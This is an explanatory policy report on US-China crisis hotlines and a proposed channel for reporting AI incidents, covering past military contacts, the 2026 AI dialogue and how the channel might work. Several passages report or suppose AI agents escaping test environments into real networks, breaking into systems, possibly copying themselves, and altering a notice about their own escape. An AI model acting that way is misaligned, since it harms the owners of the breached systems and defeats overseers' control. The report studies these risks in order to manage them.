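One explanation is that Chinese officials cannot speak until the party leadership has decided what they should say. According to Freeman and McFarland, information and orders move down the Chinese hierarchy more readily than information moves up, and officials below the top have little authority to make decisions during a crisis. A junior officer who talked directly to a foreign government would also risk accusations of foreign influence. Officials therefore wait while the leaders consult the relevant parts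 of the party and state, which can take days.

This explanation fits the twelve hours in 2001 well. It may also fit 1999, because even Jiang, who led the party, would have wanted his colleagues to agree on what to tell Clinton. It does not fit 2022 and 2023. The break in military contacts lasted more than a year, far longer than any committee needs to decide. Over the balloon, the defence ministry refused Austin and gave a reason, so somebody had made a decision.

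The refusals look more like a political signal. Withholding contact lets Beijing show anger while giving up little, since Washington usually wants the conversation more. Beijing publicly announced the 2022 cancellations as a response to Pelosi's visit. The practice also continued after relations improved in late 2023. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported that the Chinese minister had turned down a meeting with his American counterpart, the first such break in a year. Contact tends to resume when relations improve, often with a new agreement. For example, the two governments set up a working group on crisis communications in 2020, after a year of quarrels over COVID-19, expelled journalists and a closed consulate.

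Beijing has probably left calls unanswered because it did not think it needed the information they might provide. In 2020, Chinese officers thought an American attack might be close, and they took the call. In 2023, they had no reason to expect a war over a balloon, so they had little to lose by refusing to talk. Freeman and McFarland conclude from this contrast that the two governments may differ on what counts as a genuine crisis. If so, the lines are more useful than their record suggests, and Beijing might well answer in the most dangerous cases. But an AI incident could look minor in Beijing and alarming in Washington, or the other way round, and the government that saw no danger might not answer.

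Silence can also be a way of bargaining. Chinese strategists have described crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and since around 2000 military writers have developed a doctrine of controlling a crisis, if necessary by escalating it. A quick, reassuring call would relieve pressure that commanders are meant to use under this doctrine. The Hainan case is at least consistent with this, since Beijing held the crew until it had a letter it could present as an apology. The evidence is indirect, however, because leaders' decisions in a crisis may have little to do with what strategists publish.

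If calls go unanswered because the chain of command is slow, better design would help. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text line on which a duty officer can confirm that a message has arrived without replying to it. But better design won't help much if the leadership has decided that nobody should talk.

### A seatbelt for a speeding driver

A third explanation is that Beijing does not want the lines to work too well, because they could create moral hazard, the tendency of people who are protected against a risk to take more of it. Chinese critics argue that a crisis line encourages the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China's coast, as a seatbelt encourages a speeding driver to go faster. China would prefer the United States to operate more cautiously there or go elsewhere.

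The argument does not require the line to make war more likely, which is what gives it force. Suppose that American aircraft fly 400 missions a year near the Chinese coast, that one mission in 1,000 leads to a collision or something like it, and that one such incident in ten grows into a serious crisis. The expected number of serious crises a year is

$$400 \times 0.001 \times 0.10 = 0.04$$

or one every 25 years. Now suppose that a reliable line halves the chance that an incident escalates, and that American commanders, knowing this, fly 600 missions instead:

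$$600 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.03$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the two governments' interests differ. Serious crises become rarer, at one every 33 years, so Washington can call the line a success. China gets the same reduction in risk but also faces 200 more flights that it considers a threat to its security, so it could reasonably refuse the bargain. A code of conduct is even worse from China's point of view, because rules for how a surveillance plane should behave near Hainan imply that the plane is allowed to be there.

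Differences in power strengthen the objection. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas the United States and China are not. Soviet and American captains harassed each other on roughly equal terms, so both navies gained from rules. If one side does most of the close surveillance, rules mainly protect that side. Uncertainty about what China might do also helps make American commanders cautious, and a weaker military may not want to reduce that uncertainty. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University makes a related point about nuclear weapons, that Beijing has put building a retaliatory force and keeping it secret ahead of reassuring its rival.

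The best reply to the argument that crisis lines encourage American risk-taking is that the United States does not seem to act more cautiously without them. American aircraft flew near China before the Defense Telephone Link existed, and they kept flying when Beijing stopped answering it. Within a month of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, two American cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait. Meanwhile, encounters were becoming more dangerous for pilots on both sides. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before, and military contacts were largely broken for over half of those two years.

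This reply is good but incomplete. American commanders have never had a line to Beijing that they could count on, so nobody has seen whether having one would lead them to fly more patrols. Patrols depend on what the navy wants to find out, how many aircraft it has and what it has promised its allies, and a phone line would probably matter much less. The Chinese argument also explains a reluctance to negotiate better than it explains a refusal to answer, yet Beijing has agreed to one mechanism after another. Once a line exists and an accident has happened, not answering protects nobody from that accident, though it may discourage the next patrol.

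The argument also applies unevenly to AI. It applies fully to an AI-piloted drone near the Chinese coast, since a channel for explaining the drone's malfunctions might encourage the Pentagon to send more. It doesn't apply when criminals are using a stolen model against banks in both countries, because neither government is behaving dangerously and a warning would not encourage either one to run more patrols. A channel could still encourage a government to push ahead with a risky system if it expected to be able to explain an accident afterwards, but this seems a minor influence compared with the commercial and military reasons for pushing ahead.

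### The talks that came back

The regular maritime talks have the best record of any of these channels, although Beijing cancelled them, along with other meetings, in August 2022 and they resumed only in 2024. In November 2024, officers held their annual maritime meeting even though the Chinese defence minister declined to see his American counterpart that month. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. They reviewed how ships and aircraft had followed the agreed rules for encounters that year and chose topics for 2027. Some proposals for an AI dialogue take these talks as their model.

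Such meetings may survive partly because cancelling them sends a weaker public signal. A minister's refusal to meet makes headlines, while few people notice whether a group of naval officers has met. Freeman and McFarland therefore favour channels that a government would gain little publicly by cancelling. Their main precedent is the ambassadors' talks of the 1950s and 1960s, which the two governments continued although neither recognised the other. The talks may often have been little more than shouting matches, but historians credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points. Freeman and McFarland also recommend appointing a non-partisan American official who would stay in post under successive presidents, so that Chinese officials would come to know them.

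The two governments have meanwhile gone back to writing agreements. On 26 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) attributed the news to a one-page Chinese statement with little detail, and the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 noted that the American list of results left the memorandum out. 愛傳媒 still expected the two sides to sign it soon, because the American military had wanted better communication for years.

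The working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American delegation came from the Pentagon's policy office, and a senior colonel led the Chinese one. The two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls these talks annual, but this was only the fourth meeting since 2020.

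Two weeks later the memorandum was still under negotiation. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks, and that both sides hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. That report rests on unnamed sources, but it attributes the delay to Washington, which most accounts of these lines would not lead readers to expect. The presidents met on 19 November. The Chinese account, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an action plan for stable relations and Xi's call for closer coordination on AI risks, but no memorandum. A Global Times review of military contacts the next day did not report a signature either.

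## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The formal agreements between the United States and China about AI are few and short. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. As of early December, there is no known public record of the channel opening, and specialists disagree about what the dialogue should achieve.

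### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and covered AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

The two delegations were a poor match. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, although officials from China's technology and planning ministries also attended. An American who wanted to discuss testing models for dangerous abilities therefore faced a diplomat whose job was managing relations with Washington. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American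 restrictions on their AI industry. Each government issued its own account, and neither announced a second session.

The next agreement came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their militaries should develop AI prudently. The United States had already made the nuclear pledge with Britain and France in 2022, so the new part was China's commitment. Unofficial talks had helped prepare for the statement. American and Chinese specialists in the Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and national security for about five years, and people in such talks can try out wording that their governments are not ready to propose. It is hard to know how much they contributed to the Lima statement, because neither government has published its drafts.

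The pledge is narrow. It doesn't define human control or provide a way to check compliance, and it covers the decision to use a weapon but not the software that informs that decision. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still act on a false alarm from an AI system that had misread radar data. Even so, the pledge showed that the two governments could agree on a sentence about military AI during a dispute over chips.

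### Mythos and the return of official talks

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the AI talks did not resume that year. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to break through the smaller of its simulated company networks.

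In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. Officials in Beijing were alarmed too. Chinese banks and power companies use some of the same software as American ones, but Anthropic does not sell its models to Chinese-owned companies, so Chinese engineers could not use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker did.

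Mythos seems to have changed the diplomacy by giving the two governments a shared problem, since criminals with a similar model could attack banks in either country. It also seems to have made AI a concern of the Treasury, whose secretary was already negotiating with China about tariffs. The evidence for both effects is mostly the order of events. Relations were already improving after a trade truce, and Biden and Xi had shown that such talks were possible, so an AI dialogue might have started without Mythos, though probably later and perhaps under a different department.

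Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. According to CCTV News, he and Xi had a constructive exchange about AI and agreed to hold government talks on it. Fudan University (2026) said the meeting helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of American specialists and others, was more cautious about the new channels for consultation, and its introduction calls their promise uncertain.

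Preparations took the whole summer. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue, and Asia Times (2026) expected the September summit to cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, which was an American grievance. On 7 September, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments were in contact about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). The next day, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

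Despite the accusation, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 20 September for eight hours at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry later described part of this round as the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. Bessent announced that the two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in November and set up an emergency line. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) mentions AI agents that escape control among the risks on which they hoped to agree. The main worry in April had been what people might do with a powerful model, but after several models reached real systems during tests that summer, officials also worried about what a model might do by itself.

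The advantage of holding the AI talks within the trade consultations is that the trade negotiators meet often, know each other and report to their leaders, whereas the Geneva delegations met once. But neither the Treasury nor the commerce ministry is responsible for the armed forces or cyber defence, so other departments would have to supply most of the facts in a crisis. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the safety talks more easily.

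Some Chinese commentators trace the channel to a different event. On 18 September CNN reported that an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found its conclusion unsupported. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) notes that the New York talks began two days after CNN's story, but acknowledges that neither government has connected the two.

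The connection looks weak, because the AI talks had been in preparation since at least July. But American officials had known about the ship for months, and it may have influenced them before the public heard of it. An AI incident channel probably would not have prevented the boarding. The Americans would have had to ask Beijing whether a Chinese ship was smuggling nuclear parts, and would have had little reason to believe a denial.

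### One agreement, two texts

When Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the summit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the leaders had finished without an AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. A few hours later, the White House published the American text on AI in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text the next day, as the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, each three sentences long.

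| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| State of the dialogue | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | the same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

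The passages are so alike that officials almost certainly drafted them together. The most visible difference is what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and on 29 September he ordered the American government to say "super intelligence" instead. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

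The difference in wording is probably harmless, because Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so the two texts appear to have the same scope. But researchers generally use the term for AI far more capable than people, and under that definition a drone with faulty navigation software could not cause an "SI incident". The officials who write the channel's procedures will still need to define the term, so that a duty officer can understand it without knowing where it came from.

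The more important difference between the two governments' accounts is whether the dialogue already existed. The White House treated it as existing, presumably because of the New York talks, while the Chinese ministry recorded an agreement to create it. The accounts match on the channel, which both governments had only agreed to set up. CCTV News went further than either government, describing the channel as regular and institutionalised.

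Both texts leave out most of what a duty officer would need to know. Neither sets a threshold for reporting, so a government cannot tell whether to report a stolen model at once or only after someone has used it in an attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. The texts do not name an office in either capital. Bessent has led for the United States, but Huxiu observes that China has not clearly said who would take charge of the line. The texts also set no response time, although slow answers have been the main complaint about earlier lines to Beijing. They do not oblige a government that receives an alert to acknowledge it, answer questions, keep it confidential or refrain from retaliating while the facts are unclear.

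The hotline memorandum of 1963 was more detailed, with an annex that specified the cable route and even the spare parts, but it came at the end of a negotiation, and the September texts look more like the beginning of one. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. That seems a fair description of the intention, but working-level officials still have nearly all of the work to do.

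### What has happened since September?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also said the governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described this channel as something the dialogue would create, which suggests it did not yet exist.

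EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted the channel to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover a theft from an American lab, but perhaps not Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system in a third country, or an attack by criminals using an unidentified model. A week after the speech, EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

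Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. No known official text lists these guardrails, so the phrase may refer to little more than the September agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

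Whether the exchange promised for November took place depends on what counts as an exchange. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested in September that it meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, their conversation about superintelligence kept the promise. But CCTV News' Chinese summary of the agreement refers to the next "dialogue" (对话), which sounds more like a session between officials, and Bessent's list of topics would need specialists and more than a few minutes. There is no known public record of such a session in November, though officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, where both delegations were present.

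The evidence on whether the channel is operating is also incomplete. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News around the start of October that, as far as he knew, it was already running. Rudd is well connected in both capitals and may have heard about contacts that the governments have not made public. But in late September Huxiu described the channel as still a concept, and six weeks later Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to establish it. Rudd may have meant that officials could now call each other about AI, which would be useful but would depend on the particular people involved. The Washington-Moscow hotline opened ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed its memorandum. The same amount of time has passed since the Washington summit, and neither government is known to have announced that the AI incident channel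 is open, published its procedures or reported a test message.

### What are the talks for?

American specialists disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. To compare their proposals, suppose developers in both countries expect that within a year they will have a model that can break into most banks without human help.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, propose limiting the talks to technical exchange. Engineers might compare their tests of models' hacking ability, so that a developer in either country would recognise a dangerous model before releasing it. Each side gains if the other has better tests, because a model released by mistake in Shanghai could be used against banks in New York. Such talks also need little trust. Their weakness is that engineers may have to explain how an attack on a payment system works in order to explain how they test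 whether a model can carry one out. Both countries would also have to send engineers, which was a problem in Geneva.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace favours parallel steps, in which each government acts at home, for its own reasons, in ways that also make the other safer. In the bank case, Washington and Beijing might each require developers to test such a model and guard its weights, without signing anything. If one government later dropped its rule, the other would still benefit from its own. This approach suits a president who rejects global rules, and the Lima pledge works in much the same way, since each side controls only its own weapons. But neither government can tell from reading the other's rules whether companies obey them. And if each would have taken these steps anyway, the dialogue can add little beyond explaining them.

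Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, thinks the talks should be about crisis management and include red lines. For example, the governments might agree that neither will let AI agents into the networks that control the other's nuclear forces, and that any sign of such an intrusion calls for immediate contact. This approach deals most directly with the danger of war. But a red line is useful only if both sides can tell who has crossed it. Otherwise, a firm line might even push one side to respond before it knows who was responsible. Such talks would also need military and intelligence officials, who have not led the AI dialogue so far.

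Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argues for limits on the AI of both countries. If the model itself is the danger, a promise to call after it escapes does little to reduce that danger. The limits could bar both countries from training or releasing such a model until it meets an agreed standard, which would mean fewer incidents. They would also require far more verification than the two governments have ever accepted for AI, and the current American plan does not include them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

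Bessent's plan is closest to technical exchange, with an alert channel added. That seems the right place to start, because a government can give notice of a stolen model without accepting limits on its own models, and a long negotiation over limits could delay a channel that both sides already say they want. The risk is that the governments do this easier part and stop. Comparing tests would not help either government learn what the other would do if a dangerous model were loose and its owner could not be found. For that, they would need the kind of talks Triolo has in mind.

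### Chinese conditions and the question of chips

Chinese officials and commentators generally support the dialogue, but with conditions. The most practical one concerns who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. Huxiu reports that the governments have not settled this, or whether one side may set the threshold for notification by itself. If Washington could set it alone, it might demand notice when a Chinese model escaped from a test, yet treat a similar escape in California as a company's private affair. China insists on reciprocity to prevent this, and the word now appears in the phrase both governments use to describe their relationship. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) used "fairness and reciprocity" in May, and the Chinese text of September adds "respect" before those words.

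Another condition is that a deal between two countries must not replace wider governance. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, that the new mechanism looked more American than Chinese because it dealt only with safety and warnings. China had been asking for a broader approach that included ethical rules, and had recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports the question in full. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, and Xinhua quoted him as adding that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He did not say whether China was changing its position. Keeping the United Nations as the main channel is compatible with bilateral talks as long as those talks stay narrow. If the two countries began to write rules for everyone's AI,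 China would have to explain this to the developing countries it has courted by promising them a larger say.

The hardest condition for Washington is the removal of technology barriers. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state press, argues that such barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. It calls for the dialogue to cover joint research and global rules as well as safety. The most important barrier is the American control on exports of advanced AI chips, which led to a suggestion that the United States could relax some controls if China accepted stricter testing, prompt notification or even inspections.

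The case for such a trade is that chips are what Beijing wants most from Washington in this field, and that the offer may lose value with time. Chinese commentators told Asia Times that further controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Huxiu, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, adds that users preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one in only about 55 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. But users' preferences are weak evidence of which model would be better at hacking a bank, and developers also need chips to train new models and run existing ones for millions of users. The narrow gap therefore doesn't show that China hardly needs American chips, or that Washington should trade them soon.

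The main argument against the trade is that China would keep the chips after delivery but could stop sending notifications the following year. More chips would also help Chinese developers build the powerful models that the safety measures were supposed to address. And if Washington gave chips in exchange for warnings that benefit both countries, Beijing might learn to withhold warnings until it received more. Delivering the chips in small batches, each conditional on continued cooperation, would reduce the first problem, but it would also tie the channel to every later dispute about chips.

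So far the governments have kept chip controls separate from talks on AI risks. Greer said that chip controls were not on the agenda in September. Washington tightened them again shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute was still unresolved afterwards. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new controls among the things that could strain relations in the coming months. Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI risks, just as He Lifeng had gone to New York less than two weeks after the distillation accusations. Beijing does not seem to require access to chips before it will talk about AI safety, although it may well ask for access if Washington wants inspections or limits.

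## How would an AI incident channel work, step by step?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but did not describe how it would operate. The two fullest public designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and Karson Elmgren worked on both. One is a narrow line for warnings, and the other is a standing body that would meet regularly and look after such a line, among other jobs.

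### A narrow line or a standing body

Elmgren and Koh would have civilian agencies run their voluntary, facts-only line, because political quarrels are especially likely to interrupt military contacts. The line would cover risks both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by criminals and accidental effects across a border. A government that believed the other had attacked it would take that complaint elsewhere.

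Elmgren and Koh's design has three tiers, which determine when the two sides use the channel and how it works. They base the tiers on distinctions drawn by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The forum's slides for a workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions for learning and prevention, incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority about one event, and incident response as a separate activity. Between governments, information sharing might mean a monthly note about new ways of tricking AI agents. A report would follow when an agent had escaped, and a response would begin once both sides were trying to stop it and needed to talk every hour. Elmgren and Koh say "notification" rather than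 "reporting", which sounds like a duty owed to a regulator.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, that would set notification procedures, develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups beneath it would bring together technical officials, company representatives, and civilian and military cybersecurity specialists. The governments would build the body in phases. Military accidents in the physical world, such as a stray drone, would go to existing defence channels, which the two militaries would adapt for AI.

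Godek and Elmgren take the maritime safety talks as their model because those talks are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Beijing did suspend them for a time, though, after Pelosi visited Taiwan.

In 2024 Ruhl posed a simpler choice between building a new AI hotline and agreeing explicitly to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. The second option is cheaper and quicker, but the people on those lines are not AI specialists, and the defence link is slow. The September agreement settled on a new channel. Agreeing to use the older lines as a backup would still be useful, since an official who gets no answer on the new channel needs to know where to try next.

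Ruhl also suggested an AI version of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, with advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. That would help each side learn what is normal, but it would require much more disclosure. A company has a reason to want help after a theft, but it has strong reasons to keep quiet about a model it is about to train.

The two IAPS designs complement each other because the warning line needs agreed definitions and a contact list, which the dialogue could produce. The line should not have to wait for the whole dialogue, since a provisional list and a one-page form would be enough to start with.

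### Who would answer?

The 2024 Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the talks being staffed by diplomats and White House generalists rather than by institutions able to evaluate a frontier model.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI centre could also have a diplomat as director, with a deputy from CAISI. CAISI would bring industry contacts, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models.

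In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and oversees security assessments of AI models before release. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The Cyberspace Administration has more technical knowledge than the ministry. It is both a party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh would deal with it in its state role. They hope it could pass a notice to specialists without first sending it up the political chain.

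Asia Society gives reasons to doubt that either government could staff such a desk well. It finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand frontier models have little power and officials with power lack the means to evaluate them. CAISI cannot order a company to do anything. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has far more influence and will insist on a major role in assessing models. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, has few staff for this work and little experience with AI.

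China has no agency like CAISI. CnAISDA, which represents China's AI safety community abroad, is a network of laboratories, university institutes and think tanks that does no testing itself, although several members do. The foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct other agencies and relies heavily on outside experts. The Cyberspace Administration is better connected. Its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, and Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the commission above it. Asia Society therefore expects the Cyberspace Administration's assessments of AI threats to reach the leadership quickly. That speed would help if the leaders have to approve every reply, but the same connections make a technical notice less likely to stay among technicians.

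These weaknesses would damage the standing dialogue more than a warning line, because agreeing on how to evaluate a dangerous model requires officials with both knowledge and authority. A warning line needs a duty officer, a specialist on call and an up-to-date list of phone numbers, which either government could manage. The list would have to include the companies, but Lim and Kok (2026) observed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the American proposal lacked private-sector involvement.

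### From message to acknowledgement

A good notice is short and has the same items in the same order every time. Elmgren and Koh would base the template on existing ways of classifying AI incidents, such as the OECD's Common Reporting Framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Those schemes work best once somebody has established the facts. Nobody has done that in the first hours of an incident, so a notice also needs room for what the sender does not know.

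A workable form might have the sender state what happened, when it began, which systems it has affected and whether the AI system is still running. The sender would also say what the receiving side can do to protect itself and when the next message will come. For the cause, the form could borrow wording from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who has proposed a military hotline on which, AsiaOne reports, a government could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option may be the most valuable, because it lets an official send a warning before anyone can explain the event.

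The receiver must also be sure the message is genuine. AI can imitate a minister's voice, so the first notice should be written, with a digital signature that the receiving computer can check. The two governments would exchange the keys for these signatures in person, much as Washington and Moscow once exchanged cipher tapes through their embassies. The equipment should be separate from both ministries' ordinary networks, since an AI agent loose on those networks might read or alter a notice about its own escape. A valid signature shows which office sent the message, but not whether that office is telling the truth.

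Translation is easiest if each side writes in its own language, as on the 1963 hotline, and if officials have agreed beforehand on how to translate every fixed item. Free text is riskier. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so officials in Beijing could read an American "safety incident" as a breach of national security. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that the two governments may use words such as "controllable" with different aims, one to protect users and the other to protect the country's technology from foreign threats. Software can draft a translation in seconds, but a person who knows the language and the subject should check it, and the original should always accompany it.

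Acknowledging a message and answering it should be separate duties. A duty officer could confirm receipt within, say, fifteen minutes, under standing orders that require no further approval. Within an hour, a named specialist would confirm having read the message. A substantive reply would have no fixed deadline, because Chinese officials may need days to get one approved. Washington would still know from the confirmations that its warning had reached someone able to use it. If no confirmation came, the sender would switch to the backup lines at once.

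The two sides would keep the line in use through practice. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies. A daily test message can confirm that the equipment works, but not that the duty officer knows which engineer to wake. To check that, the two sides would need to run drills with invented incidents, some of them on a Sunday night or during the Chinese New Year, and record how long each step took.

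The line also needs routine messages to carry. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. The former officials rated only two above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The poll is tiny and drew mostly on Kimmel's own contacts, but the second topic would suit the line well. Companies in both countries run the same open-source code, so the staff could send each other notes about flaws that already have fixes.

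### A worked case

Two incidents similar to the case below have already happened, though not in China. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. In July, according to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Suppose a lab in San Francisco is testing how well a new agent can break into a simulated network. The agent finds a way onto the real internet and breaks into the systems of a company in Hangzhou that supplies software to hospitals. At 6 p.m. on a Friday in January, an engineer notices the traffic and halts the test. It is 9 p.m. in Washington and 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. The lab does not yet know where the agent has been or whether it has left copies of itself.

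The first report comes four hours later, after the lab's security team has traced the traffic to Hangzhou and its lawyers have argued about whom to tell and how much to admit. The process could first stall here, because no law requires a call that night and a company will want to be certain before it confesses to breaking into foreign hospitals. In this scenario, the lab calls CAISI, where it is one in the morning. If CAISI has nobody on duty, the warning waits until morning, or until Monday if it is the weekend.

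The government's assessment takes another three hours. CAISI's specialists ask the lab for its records and judge whether its account is plausible. The State Department has to find out whether any American agency was involved, because a notice that wrongly called the intrusion an accident would be disastrous. The NSA may then object to sending anything, because Chinese defenders who search the servers for the agent might also find American spying tools. This objection could hold up the notice for days, since few of the officials involved would be allowed to know the reason. One remedy is a rule, agreed in advance, that the notice goes out after three hours unless a named senior official takes responsibility for stopping it.

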